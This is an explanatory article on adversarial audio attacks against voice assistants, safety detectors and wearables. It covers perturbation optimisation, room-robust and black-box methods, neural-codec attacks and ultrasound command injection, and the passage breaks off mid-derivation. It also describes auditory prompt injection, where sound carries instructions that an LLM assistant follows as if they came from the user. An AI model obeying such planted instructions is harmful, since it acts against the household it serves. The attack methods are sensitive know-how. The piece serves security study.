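# Adversarial audio attacks on smart homes, wearables and safety devices

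## How household devices listen and how they can be attacked

Adversarial audio is sound designed so that a machine interprets it differently from a human listener. A song may carry a faint added signal that a smart speaker interprets as a command, or a burst of noise may keep a detector from recognising a smoke alarm. Researchers first studied the effect in image classifiers, where tiny changes to the pixels altered the label, and then found it in models that process speech. Adversarial audio matters in the home because smart speakers, voice-controlled locks and appliances, wearables and alarm detectors all act on a machine-learning model's interpretation of sound, often without a person checking it first.

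A plain recording of "turn off the heating", played through an open window, does not meet this definition, because a person would hear the same command that the device recognises. It is still a baseline, because where plain speech works, an attacker needs adversarial audio only to keep the people in the room from noticing.

### Assistants in homes in late 2026

The two assistants most relevant here, Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, run on large language models. Amazon opened Alexa+ to all US Prime subscribers in February 2026, after a year of testing. According to MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026), Alexa+ uses models from Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, and can order food, book rides and control smart home products. Quartz reported that by May it had also reached the United Kingdom, Canada, Mexico, Spain, Italy, Germany and Austria.

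Gemini for Home is replacing Google Assistant on speakers, displays, cameras and doorbells. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists twenty countries with early access, and in November 2026 Google announced six more, including India and Brazil. Everyone in a home gets the new assistant at once, and the home cannot go back to the old one.

It is hard to say how many homes have a language-model assistant that can open a lock, because Amazon's and Google's figures count customers or devices rather than households. In October 2026, Amazon said that hundreds of millions of customers were using its "new Alexa experiences" (Amazon, 2026). That may well include people who have never spoken to a speaker, because Amazon also gives the Alexa name to its store's shopping assistant, which more than 400 million customers had used within a year, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says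 more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026). Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption* (2026) reports that Amazon has sold over 600 million Alexa devices and that 97% of all those it ever shipped can run Alexa+, but sales figures include devices that are no longer in use. For Google, *Empowering Service Providers and Hardware Partners with Gemini for Home* (Akella, 2026) refers to "hundreds of millions of devices" within reach of the company's home software.

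It is becoming ordinary for smart speakers to connect to locks and heating. Amazon's newest Echo Dot, a $99.99 speaker, has a built-in hub that links it to compatible lights, locks and thermostats. Amazon reports in *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) that customers who upgrade to Alexa+ use it nearly 50% more for smart home control in the first month.

### One command, from the air to the thermostat

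A person in the kitchen might say the wake word, the phrase that makes an assistant start processing speech as a command, and then "turn off the heating". The voice crosses the room as pressure waves, which weaken with distance and mix with their own reflections from the walls. According to *Sok*, a survey of attacks on voice-controlled systems by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), the waves move a small plate in the most common type of microphone. This movement changes an electrical capacitance, and a circuit turns the change into an electrical signal. Anyone who can get sound to the plate can interfere at this stage, including a visitor, a neighbour at the window or the maker of a video playing on the television. Some attackers exploit the microphone hardware itself, using ultrasound or a laser instead of audible sound.

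A converter then measures the electrical signal thousands of times a second and records each measurement as a number. Software cleans the signal by keeping the frequencies that carry most speech (300 to 3,400 hertz in Xu and colleagues' account), removing echo and using several microphones to separate the voice from other sounds. This makes attacks harder, because a perturbation, the small signal an attacker adds to a recording to change a model's output, has to survive the cleaning. But trained models now do part of the cleaning. The new Echo Dot, for example, filters background noise with AI on the device, and an attacker could in principle try to mislead that filter too.

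A small model on the device checks the audio stream for the wake word. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) explains that the device usually recognises only the wake word and sends whatever follows through the home router to the provider's cloud. An attacker can try to make the model wake the device falsely or miss a real wake word. Some speech needs no wake word at all. When Continued Conversation is switched on, Gemini for Home keeps listening for a few seconds after each answer, and any speech in that window can go directly to the next stage. Google's list of changes for June 2026, which Droid Life's *Google Home and Gemini for Home Just Got Massive Updates* (2026) reproduces, includes better filtering of background speech in this mode, so some speech not meant for the assistant had evidently been getting through.

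In the cloud, a speech recogniser turns the speech into text. It cuts the signal into short frames, computes how the energy in each frame spreads over the frequencies, and uses these features to estimate which speech sounds the person made. Another component estimates which word sequences are likely, so that after "turn off the" the recogniser chooses "heating" over "eating". Newer recognisers do all of this in one neural network. In both designs, a perturbation slightly changes the numbers the recogniser computes from the sound, so that a different sentence scores highest.

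Some assistants use an audio language model, which processes sound directly instead of a transcript. The model may also call tools (other programs that carry out tasks). An attacker can influence such a model through background noise and tone of voice as well as words, and the defender may have no transcript to check before the assistant acts.

The assistant then chooses an action. In the older design, software extracted the user's intent from the text and passed it to a matching "skill", which is similar to an app. Amazon's *What is an Alexa-Enabled Smart Home?* explains that device makers connected their products through interfaces that each came with a set of ready-made phrases. An attacker's best option was to produce one of those phrases. Alexa+ can work from a loose description. In Amazon's example, a customer mentions that a child's football shirt needs a deep clean but can only be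 washed cold, and the assistant picks a suitable programme from the thirty on the washing machine. In July 2026, Amazon was still offering this kind of integration to device makers as a preview, and the lock brand Yale Home was among the first to use it.

Looser matching gives an attacker many more sentences that operate the same switch. A language model may also follow instructions that its user never gave. In auditory prompt injection, a third party places such instructions in sound, and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user.

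Before it acts, the assistant may check whether the speaker is authorised to give the command. Speaker verification checks whether the voice matches a stored one, regardless of the words spoken, while some locks require a PIN. Google lets a household restrict searches of its camera history to people whose voices the system recognises. Turning off the heating commonly requires no check, because a shared speaker is meant for anyone in the room. An attacker can imitate a voice with a recording or a synthetic copy, or choose an unprotected command.

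The assistant's cloud then sends the instruction to the thermostat maker's cloud, which passes it to the thermostat. For Alexa, according to Amazon, this message is called a "directive", and the maker's software sends back a response. An attacker who uses sound can't alter the message at this stage and doesn't need to. The directive looks the same whether a resident or a doctored song triggered it, so nothing in it would cause the thermostat to reject it.

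Edu and colleagues count every component on this path as a possible point of attack, including the router and the cloud services. Breaking into a router or cloud service is ordinary hacking, which Xu and colleagues exclude by assuming that the system runs on a trusted platform with encrypted communication. Research on adversarial audio generally excludes it too, and assumes that the attacker controls only some of the sound.

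### Two routes without a spoken command

A sound event detector is a model that recognises non-speech sounds such as breaking glass or a smoke alarm. The device turns audio into features as it would for speech, and the model scores them against the events it knows. If a score passes a threshold, the device raises an alert. It doesn't wait for a wake word or verify a voice. An attacker can cause a false alert by playing a sound that the model scores as breaking glass, or suppress a real alert by adding sound that pushes the event's score below the threshold.

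The consequences of a wrong label depend on the product. A list of changes reproduced by Droid Life shows that by June 2026 Google's cameras could include sounds such as barking dogs and alarms in their written descriptions of events, and in November Google gave breaking glass as a further example. The feature is part of the company's most expensive home subscription and covers only events already triggered by motion, so sound alone should not produce a false report. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* explains that the cameras can also start a household routine without a spoken command, but the trigger is visual. If a maker lets a recognised sound start a routine, a false label could switch a device directly instead of only sending a phone notification.

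Sound can also attack a device through its motion sensor instead of its microphone. A fitness band or phone senses movement with a chip that contains a tiny mass on springs, and the chip reports how far the mass shifts. Sound is vibration, so a loud tone near the frequency at which the mass naturally swings can shake it. The chip then reports movement that the wearer never made, and software may count it as steps. The attacker has altered the measurement before any model interprets it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat hearing and motion as separate senses, each with its own weaknesses, in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of attacks on machines that sense and act in the physical world. They also stress that errors in sensing grow as they pass into reasoning and action, which is a reason to examine what a sensor's readings control as well as the sensor.

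### Kinds of attack and how to measure them

An adversarial attack adds a perturbation *δ* to a recording *x* to change the output of a model *f*. An untargeted attack succeeds when *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *f*(*x*), while a targeted attack succeeds only when *f*(*x* + *δ*) equals an output the attacker chose in advance. An untargeted attack is enough to stop an assistant from recognising its owner's commands, but making it transcribe a pop song as "turn off the heating" requires a targeted one. Targeted attacks are usually much harder because only one of the many possible wrong outputs will do.

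Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate which way each tiny change to the sound will move the output. A black-box attacker can only observe outputs, and has to use trial and error or prepare the sound on a different model in the hope that it will also work on the target. Xu and colleagues associate white-box knowledge with open-source systems and the black-box case with commercial ones. They add that an attacker may own the same type of device as the victim. Such an attacker can rehearse at home for weeks before coming near the target.

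An attacker can play the sound over the air, through a loudspeaker to a real microphone, or feed the model an audio file directly. With a file, the model receives the audio exactly as the attacker wrote it. Over the air, the loudspeaker distorts the sound, and the room adds echoes and background noise such as a refrigerator's hum. A successful attack from a file shows that the model has a weakness, but it takes a test over the air to show that the weakness matters in a home.

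The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's chosen outcome occurred. Xu and colleagues pair it with the greatest distance at which an attack still works. The success rate depends on which outcome is counted. If a sound wakes the speaker in 90% of trials, the recogniser produces the right sentence in 80% of those, and the assistant carries it out in 70% of those, the whole attack works about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). Someone who tested only the recogniser would report 80%. Repeating an attack raises its chance of success. An attack that works three times in ten has an 83% chance of working at least once in five tries, provided that the tries are independent and nobody intervenes.

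### Decibels and signal-to-noise ratio

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to keep the perturbation quiet, and papers report how quiet in decibels (dB). A decibel figure expresses a ratio on a logarithmic scale. The signal-to-noise ratio says how much stronger the original sound is than the perturbation:

SNR = 20 × log₁₀ (amplitude of the original ÷ amplitude of the perturbation)

Amplitude is the size of the wave's swings. Power, the energy delivered per second, grows with the square of the amplitude. A higher ratio means the perturbation is harder to hear.

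| Signal-to-noise ratio | Amplitude of the perturbation, relative to the original | Power, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | equal | equal |
| 10 dB | about a third | a tenth |
| 20 dB | a tenth | a hundredth |
| 30 dB | about a thirty-second | a thousandth |
| 40 dB | a hundredth | a ten-thousandth |

Some papers instead give the perturbation's level relative to the original, so 30 dB becomes −30 dB. Decibels also measure loudness relative to a fixed reference near the quietest sound a person can hear. On that scale, conversation at one metre is roughly 60 dB.

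When an attack is played over the air, the perturbation's level matters relative to both the speech and the background noise in the room. Suppose a loudspeaker plays speech at 60 dB, measured one metre away, with a perturbation 20 dB below it, at 40 dB. In open space, each doubling of the distance reduces both levels by about 6 dB, so at four metres the speech has dropped to 48 dB and the perturbation to 28 dB. The perturbation is still 20 dB below the speech, but if the room has a background hum of 35 dB, it reaches the microphone with less than half the amplitude of the hum. Echoes make the drop smaller indoors, but background noise can still easily drown out a perturbation too faint for people to notice.

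The ratio also doesn't determine whether people will notice the added sound. It is normally averaged over a whole recording, but a perturbation that is inaudible during a drumbeat may be easy to hear in the pause after it. Loud music also hides added sound of similar pitch far better than it hides a whistle several octaves higher. Listening tests are therefore better evidence than a decibel figure that an attack is inconspicuous.

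### Three levels of harm

A nuisance annoys people but does no further harm. According to T3's *Google Home’s new updates include smoother Gemini responses*, Google set out in November 2026 to reduce a fault that made Gemini speakers answer "Sorry, I didn't understand" when nobody had spoken. This nuisance involved no attacker, but deliberately triggering such replies, even at three in the morning, would still fall in the same category.

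Loss here means loss of money, privacy or secure access. Alexa+ can pay for some bookings and tickets with the card saved in the customer's Amazon account, so a hidden command that bought a ticket would cost the customer money. A front door that unlocks for a stranger counts as a loss of secure access, even if nothing is stolen.

A safety harm is an injury or a missed rescue. For example, a deaf resident may rely on a detector that sends an alert to a phone when the smoke alarm sounds. If other noise keeps the detector from recognising the alarm, no alert is sent and the resident stays asleep.

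The level depends on the consequence, not on how sophisticated the attack sound was. The same command to turn off the heating is a nuisance on a mild May evening but dangerous for a frail person living alone in January.

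## Recordings altered to mislead speech recognition

For about ten years, researchers have made recordings that a speech recogniser transcribes as a command while people hear noise, a song or a different sentence. These recordings have become very effective when given to a recogniser as a file, but are much less effective when played to a commercial smart speaker across a room.

### Why a recogniser produces words that nobody hears

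People and speech recognisers rely on different properties of a sound. The features that a recogniser computes leave out details that help people understand speech, so a sound can keep the features of "open the door" but lose most of what makes the phrase intelligible to people. A change too small for people to notice can also shift the features, and a network with many parameters may respond in ways that its training did not rule out. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, call these gaps blind spots.

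Many of the attacks target DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser. It divides each second of sound into 50 frames and, for each frame, assigns a probability to every letter, a space and a blank. It then looks for a likely sequence, merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that "h h e _ a a t" becomes "heat". An attacker can shift the probabilities, frame by frame, until that sequence is the most likely, without having to synthesise a voice saying "heat".

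### The calculation behind an attack

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem. In its common form, the attacker looks for the perturbation *δ* that minimises

loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *t*) + *c* · ‖*δ*‖²

Here *x* is the original recording, *f* the recogniser and *t* the target text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the recogniser gives to the target, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The term ‖*δ*‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the recording, and the constant *c* sets the weight given to quietness. If *c* is too large, the search finds a very quiet perturbation that never produces the target. Carlini and Wagner multiply the loss by the constant instead, which expresses the same trade-off. They also cap the loudness of the perturbation and lower the cap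 after each success until the search finds no further solution.

A white-box attacker solves the problem in small steps. In each step, the attacker measures the loss, works backwards through the network to find how a slight increase in each sample of the recording would change the loss, and moves every sample a little in the direction that lowers it. Engineers train neural networks in much the same way, except that they adjust the network's parameters instead of the recordings.

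Suppose a toy recogniser chooses between "on" and "off" from a recording of only two samples, 0.30 and 0.50. It computes the score 4 × (first sample) − 6 × (second sample) = −1.8 and converts this into a probability for "off" of 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.8) = 0.142, so it outputs "on". The attacker wants "off", for which the loss is −ln 0.142, or 1.95. Working backwards from the loss gives a slope of −3.43 for the first sample and +5.15 for the second, so the attacker raises the first and lowers the second. With a step size of 0.02, the samples move to about 0.37 and 0.40. The probability of "off" rises to about 0.29 and the loss falls to about 1.25. If *c* is 1, the penalty for loudness adds only 0.015, much less than the fall in loss. After two more steps, the probability passes one half and the recogniser outputs "off".

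The samples in this example have to change a lot because there are only two. A second of speech usually has 16,000. If each one affected the score a tenth as much as the first sample does here, shifting every sample by 0.0003 would raise the score by 1.9, which is enough to change the answer.

That sum assumes that the score always changes in proportion to the sound, as it does in the toy example. Some researchers had explained attacks on image classifiers largely in this way. Carlini and Wagner found that the explanation accounts for less in attacks on speech recognition. When they moved a recording a long way in the direction that looked best at the start, the loss fell at first, then levelled off before the target phrase appeared. They had to recalculate the direction repeatedly to produce the phrase. A single step could still cause a wrong transcription, but they could not choose what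 it would be.

### From garbled noise to near-identical recordings

The sounds used in early attacks were not designed to seem normal. In 2016, for *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues converted spoken commands into the kind of features that recognisers use, then turned the features back into sound, which removed much of what people listen for. They adjusted the result until a recogniser still accepted it but they could no longer understand it themselves. The method required no knowledge of the recogniser's parameters. They then played three commands through a loudspeaker to two phones about three metres away running Google's voice software, with background noise 15 dB below the commands. Online workers, who could replay the sounds and earned a bonus for correct answers, tried to transcribe the same commands.

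| Command | Phones recognised plain version | Phones recognised garbled version | People understood plain version | People understood garbled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The researchers judged their garbled version of "Call 911" unintelligible, but nearly all listeners understood it. Attackers evidently cannot rely on their own hearing to judge what a household will notice.

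The team did much better with white-box access to CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser of an older statistical design. They shortened each speech sound to a few frames, so that Sphinx could still recognise the commands but people rarely understood them. Only one of the listeners' 377 transcriptions captured the meaning of a command, compared with 74% for ordinary speech. When the researchers placed a garbled command between two spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. Most seem to have taken it for noise, although a resident might still investigate a burst of noise from a loudspeaker.

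Carlini and colleagues also trained a detector to separate garbled commands from normal speech. It caught 99.8% of garbled commands made by the same black-box method as those in its training data, and wrongly rejected two genuine commands in a thousand. The 99.8% figure is widely quoted, but the detector caught only 69.3% of 51 commands made by the white-box method, which its training data did not include.

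Carlini and Wagner added quiet perturbations to 100 recordings of speech. They chose ten wrong sentences at random for each recording and made DeepSpeech produce the chosen sentence exactly in every case. On average, the peak of the perturbation was 31 dB below the peak of the recording, a figure that isn't directly comparable to a signal-to-noise ratio averaged over a whole recording. Each example took about an hour to compute on one graphics processor. The attack also worked on clips of classical music, with a perturbation about 20 dB below the music. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing was easiest, and could be done with a perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech.

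All of these results apply only to digital audio files. The recordings stopped working when the researchers played them through a loudspeaker, and even faint random noise added to the file could make the attack fail. Carlini and Wagner could make a recording withstand such noise by making the perturbation about 10 dB louder, or withstand MP3 compression by making it about 15 dB louder.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) wanted to hide commands in audio that people would play willingly. In *CommanderSong*, they embedded twelve commands, including "Echo open the front door", in 26 songs. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit popular among speech researchers. When they fed the songs to Kaldi as files, it recognised every word of every command, at signal-to-noise ratios between 14 and 18.6 dB.

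The attack relied partly on the song itself. Kaldi did not recognise the perturbation alone as the command. When the team started from silence instead of a song, the result sounded much like the spoken command, so listeners could notice it. The team concluded that fragments of the music combine with the perturbation to form speech sounds. Later experiments in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) fit this explanation, since hiding "open the door" required a louder perturbation in a cello suite than in a pop song with singing.

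Schönherr and colleagues instead put the perturbation where a listener is least likely to notice it. They used masking, the effect by which loud sound hides quieter sound of similar pitch. MP3 compression uses the same effect to save space, by removing sound that masking would hide. The attack works out how much energy masking would hide at each moment in each frequency band, and adds the perturbation there.

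Kaldi transcribed the hidden text in up to 98% of cases, and preparing a ten-second file took less than two minutes. The best signal-to-noise ratio was 21.8 dB, compared with 15.3 dB for CommanderSong. But when the team kept strictly to the masking thresholds, 9 of 100 attempts with music failed even after a long search. Allowing some sound above the thresholds helped.

Twenty-two people listened to original and altered speech over headphones in a soundproofed room and transcribed it. They got about 12.6% of the words wrong in both cases, and nobody made out the hidden text. In a separate test, listeners compared each altered recording with its original and usually rated the original higher. So they could often hear the change, but people at home wouldn't have the original for comparison.

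These attacks targeted Kaldi, and it is unclear whether real smart speakers use it. Schönherr and colleagues partly reverse-engineered the firmware of an Amazon Echo and concluded that it used Kaldi. Yuan and colleagues, writing in the same year, knew of no commercial device that did. Neither team tested its recordings on an Echo, and Schönherr and colleagues tested theirs only by feeding audio files directly to Kaldi.

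### Why most files fail in a room, and how attackers compensate

A loudspeaker cannot move fast enough to reproduce very sharp spikes in a signal, and both loudspeakers and microphones weaken some frequencies more than others. A perturbation may depend on the parts of the signal that they lose. Background noise also adds random changes.

Echo causes a subtler problem by mixing each moment of the sound with earlier ones. Suppose a perturbation raises one sample by 0.010 and lowers the next by 0.010, and a wall returns an echo one sample later at half strength. The second change reaches the microphone as −0.010 + 0.005 = −0.005, half its intended size. A real room returns thousands of overlapping echoes, and they change when somebody moves the speaker or opens a door. Ordinary speech remains recognisable because developers train recognisers on speech with echoes, and because a spoken word has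 much more energy than a recogniser needs.

Engineers describe a room's echoes by its impulse response, the sound that comes back after a single sharp click. Combining a recording with an impulse response, an operation called convolution and written ∗, predicts how the recording would sound in that room. Yakura and Sakuma built this prediction into the attack. They collected 615 impulse responses from research databases and looked for one perturbation that would work across them. In simplified form, they minimised the average, over many rooms *h* and samples of noise *w*, of

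loss(*f*(*h* ∗ (*x* + *δ*) + *w*), *t*) + *c* · ‖*δ*‖²

They also confined the perturbation to frequencies that ordinary equipment reproduces well.

Averaging the loss over several rooms can change which perturbation an attacker should choose. If one perturbation has a loss of 0.1 in a bedroom and 6 in a kitchen, and another has a loss of 1 in both, an attacker who considers only the bedroom would choose the first. But the first averages 3.05 over both rooms, so the second is better. Computing the full average would take too long, so Yakura and Sakuma drew a few rooms at random at each step. The method came from earlier work on images, in which researchers averaged over camera angles and lighting so that a printed picture would still mislead a classifier.

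To measure what the simulated rooms contributed, Yakura and Sakuma removed them and kept the noise and the frequency limit. The attack still worked over the air, but the perturbation had to be about 4 dB louder than the music. With the simulated rooms included, it was 9 to 12 dB quieter than the music.

These are the main results over the air from the early studies:

| Attack | Recogniser | Equipment | Distance | Success |
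|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, black-box garbled commands | Google's voice software on two phones | Loudspeaker in a conference room | About 3 m | 40–95%, depending on the command |
| Carlini and colleagues, white-box garbled command | CMU Sphinx | Desktop loudspeaker, external microphone, very quiet room | 0.5 m | 82 of 100 plays |
| Yuan and colleagues, commands in songs | Kaldi | Three loudspeakers, recording made on an iPhone 6S | 1.5 m | 60–96%, depending on loudspeaker and command |
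| Yakura and Sakuma, phrases in music | DeepSpeech | Portable loudspeaker, external microphone, meeting room | 0.5 m | 10 of 10 plays for each of six selected recordings |

Only the first row involves a product that people used, and those commands were conspicuous noise. In the other rows, the researchers recorded the sound and passed the recording to recognition software. The white-box garbled command also depended on one loudspeaker, because the team repeatedly played and re-recorded the sound while refining it.

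The reported success rates may also overstate how reliably the attacks work. For the file tests, Yuan and colleagues measured the share of a command's words that Kaldi recognized correctly. If they used the same measure over the air, a rate of 90% does not mean that nine commands in ten would have run. Yakura and Sakuma tested 500 intermediate versions of each recording, playing each version ten times, and reported the quietest one that succeeded every time. Some of those perfect scores were probably partly due to luck, and a fresh set of plays might have included failures.

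Playing a recording over the air also makes the perturbation harder to hide. The songs Yuan and colleagues prepared for loudspeakers had signal-to-noise ratios below 2 dB, so the perturbation was nearly as strong as the music. About 65% of the people surveyed heard something abnormal, but most of those who described it as noise blamed the loudspeaker or the radio, and nobody identified a word of the command. In Yakura and Sakuma's listening test, between 32% and 56% noticed something odd, depending on the recording, and one listener compared it to a bad phone connection. Nobody heard the hidden phrase, and at most 8% picked it from a list of eight.

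*Imperio* (2019) extended the simulated-room method to Kaldi. Its attacks worked without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone, and in rooms whose acoustics were not used to prepare them. This matters for homes, where an attacker can rarely measure the room in advance. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) also used simulated rooms to attack a recogniser called Lingvo.

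### Attacks without access to the model

A black-box attacker cannot work backwards through the network to find the slopes, so one alternative is to estimate them. The attacker sends a recording, sends it again with a tiny change, and compares how likely the system rates the target text each time. Dividing the change in that score by the change in the sound estimates the slope.

Other methods don't use slopes. *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) uses a search modelled on a flock of birds. It starts with many random perturbations and scores each one by the model's confidence in the target. Each perturbation then moves towards the best version it has reached so far and towards the best in the whole group, and the search repeats. In one test, it misled a classifier in 99.45% of cases, but that model only sorted clips into a fixed set of classes, which is much easier to attack than free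 transcription. Commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM also misinterpreted some of the recordings, but that may be of little use to an attacker who wants a particular command transcribed.

Free transcription was much harder to attack. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) reports a 35% success rate for two-word target phrases against the DeepSpeech recogniser, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. This test also fed the audio to the recogniser as files rather than playing it aloud. The method also used the recogniser's loss for the target phrase, which a smart speaker never exposes.

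The other approach, transfer, relies on a substitute model, which may be an open-source recogniser or a smaller model that the attacker trains on the target's outputs. Transfer works when the two models respond to similar features, and an attacker can't easily tell in advance whether they do.

Yuan and colleagues tested songs made for Kaldi on products from iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech company, with uneven results. The commands "open the door" and "good night" worked every time, both as files sent to a transcription service and when played over the air to a phone app. "Airplane mode on" worked 66% of the time on the service and never on the phone. None of the songs they tried misled DeepSpeech. To make a song that misled both Kaldi and DeepSpeech, they had to run Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on top of their own, and they tested that version only as a file.

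### What stops these attacks on commercial assistants

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, tested whether the published attacks still worked. They sent files to the speech-to-text services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and played recordings over the air to five voice assistants. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts. Devil's Whisper, a later method, uses a large model and a small substitute model to hide commands in music. SMACK changes the rhythm and intonation of speech instead of adding a perturbation.

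| Attack | Google service (file) | Amazon service (file) | Microsoft service (file) | Google Home | Amazon Echo | Siri | Bixby | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled commands from 2016 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recordings made for DeepSpeech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Devil's Whisper | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SMACK | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

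The contrast is clearest for Devil's Whisper, which succeeded ten times out of ten as files on two services but never on any assistant. To find out why, Wang and colleagues played an ordinary spoken command mixed into the same music at the same power. The recognisers recognised it every time, so the music was not drowning out the command. The likelier cause is that assistants clean the sound before recognition, which may remove the perturbation and leave real speech intact.

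Assistants also tend to ignore noisy commands, to avoid waking by accident. With background noise only 5 dB below the wake word, Siri responded to 20% of genuine attempts, Bixby to none, and Google's assistant to 70%. This makes attacks harder, because a perturbation has to be loud to work across a room, but a loud one makes the recording sound like the noisy speech that assistants ignore.

Black-box searches are difficult to run against an assistant because it either carries out a command or doesn't, and gives no confidence score to show whether the last change helped. Wang and colleagues write that an accurate estimate takes a thousand or more attempts, and they cite one method that needed up to 30,000 to defeat a commercial service. If an attacker played each attempt aloud and waited ten seconds for a response, 30,000 attempts would take about three and a half days without a break. Speech-to-text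 services are quicker to query, but they limit heavy use, and Siri and Bixby had no such service to practise on. An attacker who owns the same model of speaker as the victim can search without raising suspicion, but still gets no confidence scores.

SMACK did best against the assistants, but its recordings are clear speech, so a household would hear a voice. The false transcription also has to resemble what the person hears. In one example, "typhoon is coming" became "an iPhone is coming", but the method cannot turn "typhoon" into "unlock the door".

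Ten attempts are too few to rule out an attack, because one that works a fifth of the time would still fail all ten in about 11% of such tests. The tests also predate Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, whose models and audio processing may be easier or harder to mislead. Still, in 2023, speaking to an Echo was a far more reliable way to misuse it than playing any of these recordings, since Alexa accepted most commands from any voice.

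### Voice identity and neural audio codecs, 2025–2026

In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) altered recordings of 109 English speakers so that DeepSpeech would transcribe one of 16 chosen phrases. They also checked whether speaker-verification models still matched each altered recording to the original speaker.

With the threshold set to accept one impostor in a thousand, the voice still matched in every case for the short phrases "yes" and "open the door". "Call emergency services" matched in 97% or 98% of cases, depending on the model. For one very long sentence, only 44% matched on one of the models. Smart homes mostly use short commands, so an attacker with a recording of the resident could change the words it is recognised as and still pass a lock's voice check. However, the result is white-box and digital only. DeepSpeech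 is also a design from 2014, and Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that a perturbation that misleads it may not mislead the recogniser in a 2026 speaker.

The classic method starts a new search for every recording, so it can't keep up with live speech. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, instead do the slow work once, in advance. They use a neural audio codec, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a recording into a much shorter series of numbers called latents, and the decoder turns the latents back into sound.

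The researchers train a third network, the generator, to change the latents so that the restored sound misleads a particular model. During training, they keep the codec and the target model fixed and backpropagate from the target's output to update the generator's parameters. The trained generator needs only one pass for each new recording. Because the decoder learned to produce natural-sounding audio, the researchers expect fewer jagged, audible artefacts than when an attacker changes the samples directly, but they report no listening test to confirm this.

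On one-second recordings of 35 spoken words, the codec attack made the target model choose the attacker's word in 77.65% of cases and some wrong word in 96.58%. Altering each recording took about 7 milliseconds, compared with 13 seconds for an iterative attack like Carlini and Wagner's. A rival generator that worked directly on the sound made the model choose the attacker's word more often, in 93.56% of cases, but took about 16 milliseconds. The codec attack did better against speaker verification, where it passed for a chosen speaker in 99.8% of cases.

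A processing time of 7 milliseconds could in principle let an attacker alter speech almost as it arrives. But training the generator requires white-box access to the target, and Bhattacharya and colleagues tested it only on files. Choosing among 35 known words is also much simpler than transcribing a sentence, so the 77.65% figure is weak evidence of how often the method could plant a whole command in a full speech recogniser.

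## Commands sent by ultrasound, laser and vibration

Ultrasound is sound above about 20,000 hertz (20 kHz), which is too high for people to hear, so an attacker who uses it can largely avoid choosing between a loud signal and a hidden one. A loudspeaker can play it at an intensity that would hurt at a lower pitch while the room seems silent, and a microphone can still turn it into an ordinary spoken command. Laser light and table vibrations can also carry commands into a microphone.

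### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

The attacker starts with a recording of the command, *m*(*t*), and a steady ultrasonic tone called the carrier, with frequency *f*_c. Making the carrier stronger and weaker in step with the recording gives

*s*(*t*) = [1 + *m*(*t*)] · cos(2π*f*_c*t*)

AM radio works the same way, with radio waves instead of sound. All the energy of *s*(*t*) lies close to the ultrasonic carrier frequency, so people hear nothing. A perfect microphone would reproduce *s*(*t*) in exact proportion, and the filter behind it would remove everything above the range of hearing, leaving silence.

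Real microphones and their amplifiers are slightly non-linear, which means that the output does not grow in exact proportion to the input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe this with a small squared term:

output = *A* · *s*(*t*) + *B* · *s*(*t*)²

Here *A* is the ordinary amplification and *B* measures the non-linearity. Since cos²*x* = ½(1 + cos 2*x*), the squared term splits into two parts:

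*B* · *s*(*t*)² = (*B*/2) · [1 + *m*(*t*)]² + (*B*/2) · [1 + *m*(*t*)]² · cos(4π*f*_c*t*)

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency, so the filter removes it, along with *A* · *s*(*t*). The first part passes through the filter. Multiplied out, it is

*B*/2 + *B* · *m*(*t*) + (*B*/2) · *m*(*t*)²

The constant *B*/2 makes no sound. The middle term is the command at its original pitch, and the last term is distortion.

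Suppose the "command" is a single tone of 400 hertz and the carrier is at 30 kHz, so that *m*(*t*) = *a* · cos(2π · 400*t*), where *a* sets how strongly the tone varies the carrier. The sound in the air then consists of three inaudible tones, at 29.6, 30 and 30.4 kHz. Squaring a mixture of tones creates new ones at the sums and differences of their frequencies. The sums are all near 60 kHz and disappear in the filter. Two of the differences, 30.4 − 30 and 30 − 29.6, equal 0.4 kHz, which is the original tone. The third, 30.4 − 29.6, is an unwanted tone at 0.8 kHz. After the filter, the microphone delivers

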